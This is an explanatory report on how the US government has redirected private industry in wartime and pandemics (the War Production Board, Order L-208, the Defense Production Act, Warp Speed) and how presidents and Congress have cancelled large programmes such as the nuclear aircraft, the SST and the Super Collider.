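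## How the government redirected private industry in wartime and in the pandemic

The machine tools from Brewster passed from one government customer to another, and by 1944 much of American manufacturing was producing for the federal government. McKinney (2018), in *Order L-208*, counts 300,000 warplanes, 124,000 ships and boats, and 100,000 tanks and armoured cars made between 1942 and 1945, and puts the programme's share of the world's munitions at about 40%. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, put the American share at two-thirds of what both sides made. That looks too high and may be the share of Allied output alone.

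Nearly all the firms stayed in private hands. The government redirected them mostly by placing orders, paying for factories and rationing metal, and it rarely told any of them to stop.

### Orders, plants and metal

The government redirected industry mainly through purchase contracts. Firms that had never made a tank could not quote a reliable price for one, so the Army and Navy often paid a firm its costs plus a fixed fee, which left the firm with little risk.

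A company that built a factory for war production risked having no customers for it after the war. In August 1940 the government therefore set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for factories, kept ownership of them and leased them to companies, often for a nominal rent and with an option to buy. The corporation came to own most of the country's capacity in synthetic rubber and magnesium, which had been tiny industries before the war. The CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II* notes that companies preferring to own their plants could write off the cost against tax unusually fast. Time's *War Economy* (1945) reports that business and government each paid about half of the $2 billion it cost to add 15 million tons of yearly steel capacity.

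Much of this plant was useful after the war. Mason points out in *Guns and Ice Cream* that civilian output rose by a third in 1946, which would have been impossible without factories built for the war. Field (2018) argues in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that the mass production of ships and aircraft had little relevance to the post-war economy, because nobody wanted that mix of goods again. Both could be right, since a steelworks is easier to reuse than skill in making bombers quickly.

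From January 1942 the War Production Board, a new federal agency under the former Sears executive Donald Nelson, decided who got the materials that factories needed to fill their contracts. The Court of Claims opinion in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956) describes three common kinds of order. "P" orders gave buyers priority ratings, "M" orders specified how producers were to distribute a material, and "L" orders cut or banned the manufacture of particular goods.

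Priority ratings put buyers in a queue but did not ensure that there was enough metal for everyone in it. The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced in November 1942 and had fully in force by the middle of 1943, replaced the queue with something closer to a budget. Every quarter, agencies such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission told the Board how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes needed. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment, usually smaller than its request. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, which passed shares to their suppliers. An agency that wanted more tanks had to give up some trucks or persuade the Board to take metal from another agency.

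The War Production Board could control thousands of products through three metals because nearly every weapon contained them and relatively few mills made them. Its *War Production in 1944* still tracked shipments of these metals by quarter.

### The end of civilian cars

The government first tried persuasion on the car industry. In 1940 Roosevelt appointed William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, to head an advisory board on war production. According to EBSCO, Knudsen had no real authority and struggled to get other car executives to convert their factories faster. Alfred Sloan of General Motors worried about the cost of converting the factories and later changing them back, and Henry Ford opposed American involvement in the war.

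After Pearl Harbor the government moved from requests to orders. On 4 January 1942 the federal price administrator, Leon Henderson, ordered carmakers to stop making civilian cars and trucks from 1 February, according to Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II*. The industry had expected a ban but not such short notice. Rosie the Riveter's *Rationing on the Homefront* gives 22 February as the last official day of production and 10 February as the date of the last private Ford. It also says the War Production Board issued the order less than a month after Pearl Harbor, which cannot be right because Roosevelt did not create the Board until 16 January, as the Office of the Federal Register confirms.

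The ban was almost total. Car makers had sold an average of 3.3 million cars a year from 1935 to 1941, but San Jose State University puts sales at under 223,000 in 1942 and 139 in 1943. Officials released a stockpile of about 520,000 cars and light trucks through rationing, which made the ban easier to bear.

The same companies went on to build 2.6 million military trucks, more than 600,000 jeeps and some 49,000 tanks. But they could not simply switch their car production lines to weapons. *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) compared a Cadillac car engine with the Allison aircraft engine and found that a connecting rod took 25 machining operations for the Cadillac and 93 for the Allison. Retooling a plant could take months, and because machine tools were so scarce, engineers had to adapt the old ones.

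The ban's main effect was to remove carmakers' reason to delay converting to weapons production. While a company could still sell every car it made, each month of retooling cost it a month's profit. After the ban, weapons were its best business, and the military had contracts ready that would use the same managers, workers and buildings.

### The gold mines

The Board went further with gold mining, the only industry it closed outright. By the summer of 1942 the country was very short of copper, which went into shells, wiring and almost every vehicle. Copper mines were losing miners to the draft and to better-paid work in shipyards and aircraft plants, and 13% left in a single quarter. Gold mines seemed to be the last source of experienced underground miners.

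Closing the gold mines would save little equipment, because the War Production Board had been cutting off supplies since March 1942 to mines that earned more than 30% of their revenue from gold. The argument was about where the miners would go. The Board's labour staff expected a closure to free 4,000 to 5,000 of them for copper mining. Wilbur Nelson, the geologist who ran the Board's mining branch, replied that they would go to the shipyards and aircraft plants on the West Coast instead.

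On 1 October, after five hours of argument with mine owners, the staff cut their estimate to 3,270 men, of whom only 600 were miners or muckers (the men who shovel broken rock). Nelson proposed giving the mines six months to close. The next day the War Department demanded that they close immediately, asking "whether we mean business or not". The Army was also reluctant to lend soldiers to the copper mines while gold mines stayed open. The Board gave in and issued Order L-208 on 8 October.

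The order gave gold mine owners seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. Violators could be fined or imprisoned. The smallest mines were exempt. The War Manpower Commission, which handled civilian labour, told employers west of the Mississippi not to hire gold miners without a referral from the federal employment service, but no agency could make a civilian take a job in a copper mine. Time welcomed the order as the end of "100% nonsense", its term for digging up gold and burying it again at Fort Knox.

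Gold mine owners told officials that closing the mines would free at most 750 miners and muckers for copper mining, according to Mining & Industrial News' *Nelson Orders Resurvey Of Manpower In Gold Mining*. Later counts of workers vary greatly, partly because they measure different things. *Wartime Non-Ferrous Metals Subsidies* gives the highest figure, which is for men the employment service referred to other work.

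| What the figure counts | Men | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labour staff's forecast for copper, summer 1942 | 4,000–5,000 | McKinney |
| Revised forecast of men released, 1 October 1942 | 3,270, including 600 miners and muckers | McKinney |
| Mine owners' upper estimate for copper | 750 | Mining & Industrial News |
| Referred to other employers | at least 1,600 | *Wartime Non-Ferrous Metals Subsidies* |
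| Placed in strategic metal mines, Manpower Commission estimate | 1,156 | McKinney |
| Placed in strategic metal mines, Nelson's estimate from spot checks | 497 | McKinney |
| Stayed in other mines for a year or more | no more than 100 | Court of Claims |

The reports that few gold miners moved are right. At least several hundred, and perhaps more than a thousand, went to the intended mines, but hardly any stayed. A year later, the Board's own review found that the order's benefits were small compared with the hardship it caused. An earlier review estimated that at least as many men had left the gold mines before the order as because of it.

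Higher wages drew workers to other jobs instead. Within a month of the order, the Army finished a construction project at Pando, Colorado, and released 7,000 workers, many of them with mining experience. A copper mine 20 miles away needed men, but few of the 7,000 went there. The closure may have helped more by helping to persuade the Army to lend soldiers, though only about a tenth of them had worked underground. Agencies responded to later labour shortages with draft deferments, recruiting campaigns, higher pay and more furloughed soldiers, according to a history of wartime mobilisation hosted by ibiblio.

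The Board knew the order had failed but kept it until 30 June 1945. Officials feared that reopening the mines would draw men back from other war work, and the military thought it would suggest a weakening will to win. By then many of the mines were in ruins. The Idaho Maryland mine in California had spent $75,000 a month on maintenance while swelling rock crushed its timbers, and it never made a profit again. McKinney blames this mainly on the government's fixing the gold price at $35 an ounce while costs rose. Most gold mines never fully reopened, although the government had ordered only a temporary stop.

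Under the order that stopped car production, a company could keep its workforce together and switch it to a new product for a customer who was ready to pay. L-208 instead broke up workforces and depended on each man choosing a worse job in a hotter, more primitive camp.

### How quickly the factories learned

The best-known evidence of wartime speed comes from Liberty ships, cargo ships built to one simple design. Between December 1941 and December 1944, the average labour needed to build one fell by 55%, so output per hour rose by 122% in three years. Across the whole economy, output per hour grew by an average of 2.4% a year between 1909 and 1961. According to the training association ATD (2005), the first Liberty ship built at the Calship yard in Los Angeles took 1.73 million labour hours, and the yard's fastest took 406,000.

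Economists often describe such gains with a learning curve. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time a plant's total output doubles. Written for labour hours, the rule is

$$h(n) = h(1)\,n^{-b}$$

where *h(n)* is the hours needed for the *n*th unit and *b* sets the speed of learning. If each doubling saves 20%, which was roughly Wright's figure for aircraft, then 2 to the power of −*b* is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.322. A yard whose first ship took 1.73 million hours would need 1.38 million for the second, 1.11 million for the fourth and 0.89 million for the eighth. It would reach 406,000 hours at ship number

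$$n = \left(\frac{1{,}730{,}000}{406{,}000}\right)^{1/0.322} \approx 90$$

Calship built about 300 Liberty ships, so its results fit learning at about that rate or somewhat more slowly. But this fit does not prove that practice caused the improvement, because yards were also getting better equipment all the time.

Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used Calship's records to check this. Output per worker rose as the yard added equipment and as the quality of its ships fell. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the crew. The published version (Thompson 2001) concluded that allowing for the new equipment changes estimates of learning, and that builders achieved part of the gain at the expense of quality. The fall in hours therefore came partly from investment in equipment and lower quality.

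Experience accounts for more of the productivity gains in aircraft production. Lafond and his colleagues collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with cost data on more than 500 military products. Wartime data are useful because in peacetime lower prices also raise sales, so it is hard to tell whether growing output lowered costs or lower costs increased output. Peacetime output also tends to grow steadily, which makes the effect of experience hard to separate from that of time. During the war, output rose and fell with military demand. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then collapsed, yet the hours per vehicle kept falling. Across their data, Lafond and his colleagues attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time. They warn that the split varies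 a lot between products, and they cannot separate practice on the job from other things that grow with output, such as research.

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) found that government orders did raise productivity at aircraft plants, mainly at those already close to capacity. These plants improved their methods, contracted work out and reduced absenteeism, so pressure seems to have mattered as well as practice. Added machinery explains part of the gain at Calship, but it cannot alone explain this result, because the study measured total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together.

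The government got its ships and aircraft quickly, but American manufacturing as a whole became less efficient during the war. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that total factor productivity across manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944. The sudden switch to unfamiliar products evidently lowered productivity more than learning raised it.

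### What a president can order in peacetime

The War Production Board's powers ended soon after the Second World War. In September 1950, about ten weeks into the Korean War, Congress replaced many of them with the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities and require companies to fill defence orders ahead of others. Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and purchase commitments to expand production. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property and control wages and prices, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953. It has repeatedly renewed the rest and widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include energy and disaster relief.

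The Act's allocation clause closely follows the wartime statute that the Board cited when it closed the gold mines. A president could therefore argue that it permits another order like L-208, and the Act has appeared in proposals about AI. But the clause is meant to get scarce resources to defence, and it contains no provision for stopping an activity because it is dangerous. Even under the wartime statute, the power to close the mines was open to doubt. In a Court of Claims dissent reproduced by Cetient, Judge Laramore wrote that the president could divert a mine's materials or requisition the mine but had no authority to close a business directly.

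The Supreme Court set a firmer limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. He relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. Congress had provided other procedures, but the government called the seizure provisions of the Defense Production Act too cumbersome for the crisis. In June the Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Black's opinion held that a president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute, and that Truman had neither.

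Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorisation, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it, so Truman was in the weakest position. He returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for about seven weeks.

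The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. The gold-mine owners argued that they were owed compensation because L-208 had taken their right to mine, and that the order's stated purpose of saving materials was a pretence. The Court of Claims agreed in 1956.

Two years later the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. In the opinion, published by FindLaw, the Court said the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment. The government had made a reasoned decision to suspend a wasteful use of scarce resources in wartime, and could consider the effect on labour. The Court treated the owners' losses as incidental to lawful regulation, so the government owed them nothing. The government had estimated its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million.

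The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed no compensation for closing gold mines under the wartime order L-208. Justice Harlan objected, with some reason, that the government had got all it wanted by closing the mines, so it should not matter whether it had also taken possession of them. The Court had earlier found a taking and allowed compensation when the government seized and ran a coal mine in 1943 to avert a strike. Under these precedents, closing a mine can cost the government less than running one. They are weaker support for a peacetime ban, though, because L-208 was temporary and imposed during a world war.

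### Vaccine factories before the trials ended

In May 2020 the government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort of the health and defence departments that aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. Vaccine makers normally delay large-scale production until late trials look promising, because many candidates fail. Under Warp Speed, the government paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running, accepting that it might have to throw some of the doses away.

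The government backed six vaccine candidates in parallel, two of each of three types, much as it had built the uranium plants. The contracts differed in who bore the risk. Moderna received close to $2.5 billion in 2020 for development and its first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money, but in July 2020 it accepted an order worth $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised its vaccine and the company delivered the doses. Pfizer's contract resembled the wartime purchase contracts but left more of the risk with the company.

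Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Funding had removed the usual wait between a successful trial and the first large deliveries, but it could not control when the trials finished, because enough volunteers first had to catch the disease. Severe outbreaks that autumn brought the results sooner.

Manufacturing was slower than planned. By the end of January 2021 companies had released about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the target. The contractor Emergent BioSolutions mixed up ingredients from two vaccines at a Baltimore plant that the government had paid to reserve, and ruined as many as 15 million doses. Two of the six candidates never entered general use in the United States, and a third was not authorised until July 2022.

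Warp Speed took capacity from other users, though it closed no industry. The government used the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on vaccine contracts. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for an eye disease that can threaten sight, because the factory that filled its vials had to make room for vaccines.

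## How presidents and Congress cancelled large programmes

Congress and presidents have ended many government-funded programmes, including several that had already cost billions of dollars. Stopping them is much easier than getting private firms to take on wartime and vaccine work, which required contracts, new factories and priority ratings.

### The legal machinery

A federal programme normally needs two kinds of law. An authorising law creates the programme, defines what the agency may do and often caps spending. A separate appropriation provides the money. The Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out money without an appropriation, and an official who knowingly spends more than Congress appropriated commits a crime.

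Congress can cancel a programme by repealing the law that authorised it, but it rarely needs to. It can leave the programme out of the year's appropriation, forbid the agency to spend money on it, or fund only the work of closing it down. The House and the Senate must agree on the appropriation every year, so a determined majority in either can end a programme.

In practice, programmes are safer than this suggests. Congress usually misses its budget deadline and passes a continuing resolution, which funds most existing programmes at about the previous year's level. It also bundles many programmes into one bill, so members who dislike one programme may still vote for the bill to protect another.

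Congress can also slow a project by giving it less money than it needs. GAO's *Opportunity to Improve Management of Major System Acquisitions* (1996) gives two examples from the Department of Energy. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.) A particle accelerator project at Fermilab in Illinois received 40% of the money planned for its first three years, and a security upgrade at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas received 43%. Both ran years late and exceeded their original cost estimates, partly because spending on heating, guards and administration continues during a delay.

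In July 1996 the White House budget office told agencies to request the full cost of a project, or of a usable part of it, at the start. That should protect projects from gradually losing their funding, but it also gives Congress fewer occasions to reconsider them.

When a programme loses its funding, the agency has to end its contracts. Federal contracts usually let the government terminate them even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The government then pays for the work done, a reasonable profit on that work and the cost of winding up. It doesn't pay the profit the company expected on the remaining work, which a private customer who cancelled would often owe. An agency can also wait for a contract to expire. Terminating a contract on the ground that the contractor defaulted is cheaper in principle, but the dispute can take decades. The Pentagon cancelled the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft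 on that ground in January 1991, and the lawsuits lasted until 2014.

Presidents also used to be able to leave appropriated money unspent, a practice called impoundment. In 1961 Congress voted more than President Kennedy wanted for the B-70, a supersonic bomber, and his administration declined to spend the extra. Richard Nixon went much further in the early 1970s, withholding billions of dollars from domestic programmes, including more than half of the money Congress had provided for sewage works over two years.

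Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president who wants to cancel spending must now ask Congress for a rescission, and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. Unless both chambers approve it in that time, the agency must release the money. The president may also defer spending within a fiscal year, for example to allow for contingencies, but not because he dislikes the programme. If he breaks these rules, the head of GAO can sue. In 1975 the Supreme Court also ruled against Nixon over the sewage money, in *Train v. City of New York*, but it relied on the clean-water law rather than the new Act.

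The Act is weaker near the end of the fiscal year. In late August 2025, President Trump asked Congress to rescind $4.9 billion of foreign aid that was due to expire in fewer than 45 days. Congress's auditors considered this illegal, but in September the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion frozen while a lawsuit continued. A president could try the same with a technical programme, but only with money about to expire.

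### The nuclear-powered aircraft, 1961

The Air Force wanted an aircraft that could stay in the air almost indefinitely, and studies of a nuclear engine began in 1946. General Electric worked on a "direct" design, in which air passes through the reactor, heats up and leaves as the jet. Pratt & Whitney worked on an "indirect" one, in which liquid metal carries heat from the reactor to the engine. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force each paid about half the cost.

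The government had spent $1.04 billion on the nuclear-powered aircraft programme by June 1961, including about $200 million on buildings and equipment, according to GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*. General Electric had run two jet engines on reactor heat alone in ground tests in Idaho, but nobody had built a prototype aircraft.

The bigger problem was that the Joint Chiefs of Staff could not state a definite requirement for the aircraft, even though they called the work very important and potentially very useful in 1959. In July of that year Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, concluded that no reasonable programme could produce anything the military could depend on before about 1970. The programme had by then spent $900 million, most of it on attempts to fly early and very little on a better reactor, yet it was still at least four years away from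 an aircraft that could "just barely fly".

York's office put off any flight programme and told the contractors to concentrate on better reactors. The congressional committee on atomic energy, which had supported the project in closed hearings for 11 years, still wanted an early flight, partly because it believed a flight would raise the world's confidence in American science.

President Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, halved the funding for the nuclear-powered aircraft and limited the work to one of the two engines, without saying which. Kennedy cancelled the programme two months later. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), he wrote that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion and that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". He also asked for many more Polaris and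 Minuteman missiles, which could reach Soviet targets without a crew and were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack. He cut the B-70 bomber to a few prototypes, saying that missiles had made a full bomber programme unnecessary.

The companies protested loudly, as Time reported in *Grounded by the Budget*. General Electric disputed both the $1 billion estimate and the claim that a useful aircraft was remote, according to L.A. Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011). The company had an obvious interest in disputing them. It may have been right about the cost of a first flight, which depended on the engine and airframe the government chose. Kennedy had a stronger case on usefulness, since even the project's military supporters had failed to name a mission for the aircraft.

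The government sent out termination notices on 30 March, two days after Kennedy's message and before the new fiscal year began. The Atomic Energy Commission told the two engine makers that it would not pay for aircraft work after their contracts expired on 30 April. More than 7,000 contractor employees were working on the programme. Some moved to the research that Kennedy had kept, on high-temperature materials and advanced reactors, for which the commission budgeted about $20 million in fiscal 1962. In June 1962 General Electric's aircraft team, by then renamed, presented plans for another reactor to the commission and the Air Force (General Electric, 1962).

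According to Aviation Week (1963), the auditors concluded that continual reviews and changes of direction had doomed the programme. Both were frequent. The government spent about $17 million on major buildings that the programme hardly used or never used for their intended purpose, and the Pentagon once took more than two years to answer a question from the Atomic Energy Commission. But the aims kept changing largely because the aircraft had no agreed use, and steadier management would not have helped without one.

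### Biological weapons, 1969

By the late 1960s the Army's biological weapons programme had already produced the weapons it was meant to produce, so there was no remaining cost to finish it. It began in the Second World War, with its main laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. The US arsenal came to include two types of lethal agent and three types of incapacitating agent for use against people, and two types of anti-crop weapon, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). The programme was cheap, probably costing tens of millions of dollars a year by the late 1960s.

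The biological weapons programme ran into political trouble mostly because of chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after the Army tested nerve agent nearby, and in July 1969 nerve agent leaked at an American base on Okinawa. An official review, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), noted a series of such incidents in testing, transport, disposal and overseas storage. It also found that the country had run its chemical and biological weapons programmes for decades without a fully developed national policy on either.

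Congress had already restricted the transport and open-air testing of chemical and biological agents when Nixon announced the end of the offensive biological programme on 25 November 1969. The restrictions were in a military procurement law approved on 19 November, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). Nixon's *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) state that he had decided after a National Security Council meeting the week before, and had just briefed the leaders of the relevant congressional committees. He did not need a vote in Congress, because a president can order the armed forces to give up a weapon.

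In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), Nixon complained that there had been no comprehensive review for more than 15 years. His main public argument was that biological weapons could have uncontrollable effects and might start epidemics. Officials and scientists also argued that the United States had little to gain from making germ weapons respectable, because it could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons and germ weapons might appeal most to countries that couldn't afford nuclear ones. The Virtual Biosecurity Center (2013), which summarises Tucker and Mahan's study, attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

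The order, in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, renounced all biological methods of warfare and confined the programme to defensive research, such as immunisation and safety. It also allowed research into offensive aspects of the agents where defence required it. That exception is reasonable, since a vaccine has to work against a particular agent, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell a defensive laboratory from an offensive one.

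Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970, and by 1973 the Army had destroyed its stocks. In 1971 he turned over much of Fort Detrick to cancer research, while the Army kept a defensive laboratory there. The Food and Drug Administration took over the biological buildings at Pine Bluff for a toxicology centre. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison from the stockpile, despite the president's order.

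### The supersonic airliner, 1971

Britain and France began the race to build a supersonic airliner when they agreed to build Concorde in November 1962. By April 1963, Aviation Week was reporting that foreign competition had speeded up American work. Kennedy announced an American programme that June. He told Congress that the government would pay no more than $750 million, and expected the manufacturers to pay a quarter of the development cost.

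Boeing won the competition at the end of 1966 with an aircraft that was to be larger and faster than Concorde. The original design had wings that swung back in flight, but the mechanism was too heavy and Boeing had to start again with fixed wings. By then the government was paying about 90% of the cost of two prototypes. Its expected share had grown to roughly $1.3 billion, which it hoped to recover through royalties on sales.

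Opponents first objected to the sonic boom, the shock wave that reaches the ground along a supersonic aircraft's path. William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and larger environmental groups joined the campaign. They also objected to airport noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Several prominent economists thought that an airliner with good prospects should be able to attract private investors. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who attacked wasteful spending throughout his career, led the opposition in Congress.

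Nixon wanted to continue the supersonic transport programme, and airlines had reserved 122 of the aircraft. In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove the programme's funding for the year, and the two chambers compromised by funding the work until the end of March 1971. The House voted against further funding by 215 to 204 on 18 March, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46 six days later. The government had spent less than $1 billion, and finishing the two prototypes would have cost it about another $500 million.

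Boeing was already laying off tens of thousands of workers because airliner orders were falling, and it laid off thousands more because of the cancellation. In May the House narrowly voted to revive the programme, but Boeing's chairman, William Allen, said that a restart would cost at least $500 million. The Senate refused to revive it. In the two months since the cancellation, the contractors had begun to disperse their teams, which made the decision hard to reverse.

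Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought it. The opponents' commercial judgement was probably right, although Boeing's larger aircraft might have had lower costs per passenger.

### The Superconducting Super Collider, 1993

The Super Collider was a machine for high-energy physics in Waxahachie, Texas. It would have sent protons around a 54-mile oval tunnel and smashed them together, partly to look for the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in the 1960s. The Department of Energy put the total cost at $5.9 billion when construction funding began in fiscal 1990, and at $8.25 billion a year later. In May 1993 GAO calculated that known increases would take the total past $11 billion.

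The House voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider in 1992 and again in June 1993, but both times the Senate voted to continue it. On 19 October 1993 the House rejected a compromise with the Senate by 282 votes to 143, and the Senate then agreed to end the project. President Clinton had supported the collider, but he had also promised to cut the federal deficit. GAO attributes Congress's decision to the project's escalating costs and the deficit.

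*The America That Almost Was* (2026) also attributes the cancellation to the end of the Cold War and the lack of foreign money. India had pledged $50 million, but no other country had made a commitment. Texas had contributed about $400 million, which secured the support of its own members of Congress but gave those from other states little reason to vote for the project.

When Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, the federal government had spent more than $2 billion, and at least $9 billion of work remained. Contractors had dug about 14 miles of tunnel. Congress set aside $640 million for an orderly shutdown, and some 2,000 people at the laboratory lost their jobs. Physicists moved to other laboratories or left the field, and some took mathematical jobs in finance. Private owners eventually bought the site, and a chemical company used the main building.

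CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was planning a smaller collider in a tunnel it already had. Its member states approved that machine in 1994, and the United States later contributed $531 million. CERN's physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012. The cancellation moved the discovery to Europe and probably delayed it by several years.

### Apollo's last landings and synthetic fuels

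NASA stopped ordering Saturn V rockets in 1968 and cancelled three Moon landings in 1970, one in January and two in September. By September, Congress had cut NASA's budget, the agency wanted to start on the space shuttle, and the near-disaster of Apollo 13 in April had shown that each extra flight risked a crew. The two September cancellations saved only about $40 million in that year's budget, because the rockets and much of the other equipment already existed. One spare Saturn V launched the Skylab space station, and parts of others became museum exhibits.

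In 1980 Congress asked the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to bring about the production of 500,000 barrels a day of fuel from coal, shale and similar sources by 1987. That goal depended on the price of oil, and cheap oil removed most of the case for the corporation, which closed in 1986, far short of the target. The Reagan administration also objected in principle to this kind of spending. In the early 1980s, according to GAO, the Department of Energy dropped five coal demonstration projects that had cost $459 million, because the new administration didn't think the department should pay for demonstrations.

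### How often programmes are cancelled

Famous cancellations are weak evidence of how likely cancellation is. The best available count is probably GAO's, which covers all 80 projects that the Department of Energy classed as major between 1980 and 1996. The department terminated 31 of them, or 39%, after spending more than $10 billion on them. It completed 15 and was still working on the other 34. Of the 46 projects that had ended, two-thirds had been cancelled.

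Even some of the completed projects were never used as planned. The department finished a fusion test facility in California for $364 million but never operated it, because Congress had cut its operating funds. A $234 million building in Washington State, meant for making and testing fuel for a new type of reactor, became storage and office space after Congress ended the reactor programme.

The Army cancels a smaller share of its large projects. The U.S. Army's *Army Strong* (2011), a review by an independent panel, counted 22 major programmes that the Army cancelled between 1990 and 2010, seven of them by 2000 and 15 afterwards. It does not give the total number of programmes that the 22 came from. The panel separately analysed the schedules of 40 major programmes and found that the Army had cancelled 23% and delayed 68% by an average of 2.1 years.

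| | Department of Energy, 1980–96 | Army sample, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Major programmes examined | 80 | 40 |
| Cancelled | 39% | 23% |
| Completed | 19% | not given |
| Money lost | over $10 billion | over $1 billion a year from 1996, for all cancelled major programmes |

The two rates are not strictly comparable. The Energy Department's projects were often the first of their kind, and several lost their purpose when the energy crisis and the Cold War ended during those 16 years. The Army's sample includes improved versions of existing weapons, which are easier to complete. Still, large technology projects at these two agencies seem to have had between a one-in-four and a two-in-five chance of cancellation, and the Energy Department's rate would be higher if any of its 34 unfinished projects were later cancelled.

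From 2004 the Army spent more than $3.3 billion a year on cancelled programmes, roughly a third or more of its development spending. The Future Combat System, a set of linked vehicles, sensors and robots, accounts for a large part of that. Without it, the share is still about a quarter.

The U.S. Army panel also questioned the official reasons for cancellations, which the files usually listed as "affordability" or a change in priorities. Panel members who had worked on the programmes found these reasons too general, and sometimes contrary to the facts as they knew them. A few programmes ended because the threat had changed. More often the Army had underestimated the technical risk, kept adding requirements, or started more programmes than it could pay for. The reasons that presidents and members of Congress gave for the famous cancellations deserve similar caution.

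### What the six cases have in common

| | Stage when stopped | Foreign rival | Available substitute | Cost growth | Organised opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aircraft, 1961 | Engines tested on the ground; no aircraft | Soviet Union, wrongly thought to be ahead | Missiles and ordinary bombers | $1bn spent, at least as much again needed to fly | Mostly inside the Pentagon |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Weapons in stock | Soviet Union | Nuclear weapons | Not an issue | Scientists and some members of Congress |
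| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Two prototypes under construction | Concorde and a Soviet airliner, both already flying | Ordinary jets, including the new Boeing 747 | Federal share up from $750m to about $1.3bn | Strong: environmental groups and economists |
| Super Collider, 1993 | About a quarter of the tunnel dug | CERN | Partial: work at other laboratories | $5.9bn to over $11bn | Budget cutters and some physicists in other fields |
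| Last Apollo landings, 1970 | Rockets built | Soviet Union, already beaten | None, but the main goal was met | Not the main issue | Little |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation, 1985–86 | A few projects supported | None | Cheap oil | Less important than the falling price of oil | Environmental groups and free-market conservatives |

Most often, the government cancelled programmes it could do without. Missiles could do the nuclear bomber's job, nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack, and drivers could buy ordinary petrol. The later Apollo landings had no substitute, but NASA had already met Kennedy's deadline. The collider fits this pattern least well, since no existing machine could do what it was designed to do. Its supporters struggled because most voters and members of Congress did not need its results by any particular date.

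Cost growth explains cancellation much less well than it seems to. The collider's costs grew severely, but GAO found that cost growth was also normal in projects that survived. Among 35 completed or continuing projects with usable figures, 27 had overrun or expected to, by an average of more than 70%. Work continued on one project to remove radioactive waste from tanks even though its estimated cost had risen by 835%. Somebody had to deal with that waste, whereas Congress could abandon the collider with its tunnel unfinished.

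Progress and past spending only partly protected programmes from cancellation. Congress stopped the airliner while prototypes were under construction, and Nixon gave up weapons that the Army had already made. Organised opposition probably decided the narrow votes on the airliner, but it does not seem to be necessary, since the nuclear aircraft's most effective critics were officials in the department that was paying for it. Presidents made the decision in two of the four main cases, and in the other two Congress overrode a president who wanted to continue.

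All of this evidence comes from cancelled programmes, so it can show that a feature did not prevent cancellation, but not that a feature caused it. Some programmes with obvious substitutes and rising costs continued for decades.

Presidents and Congress cancelled several of these programmes even though supporters relied heavily on the threat of foreign competition. In December 1958 an American trade magazine reported that the Soviet Union was test-flying a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, but it helped keep the American project going for two more years. Supporters of the airliner pointed to competition from Concorde, but Congress decided to leave the market to Europe.

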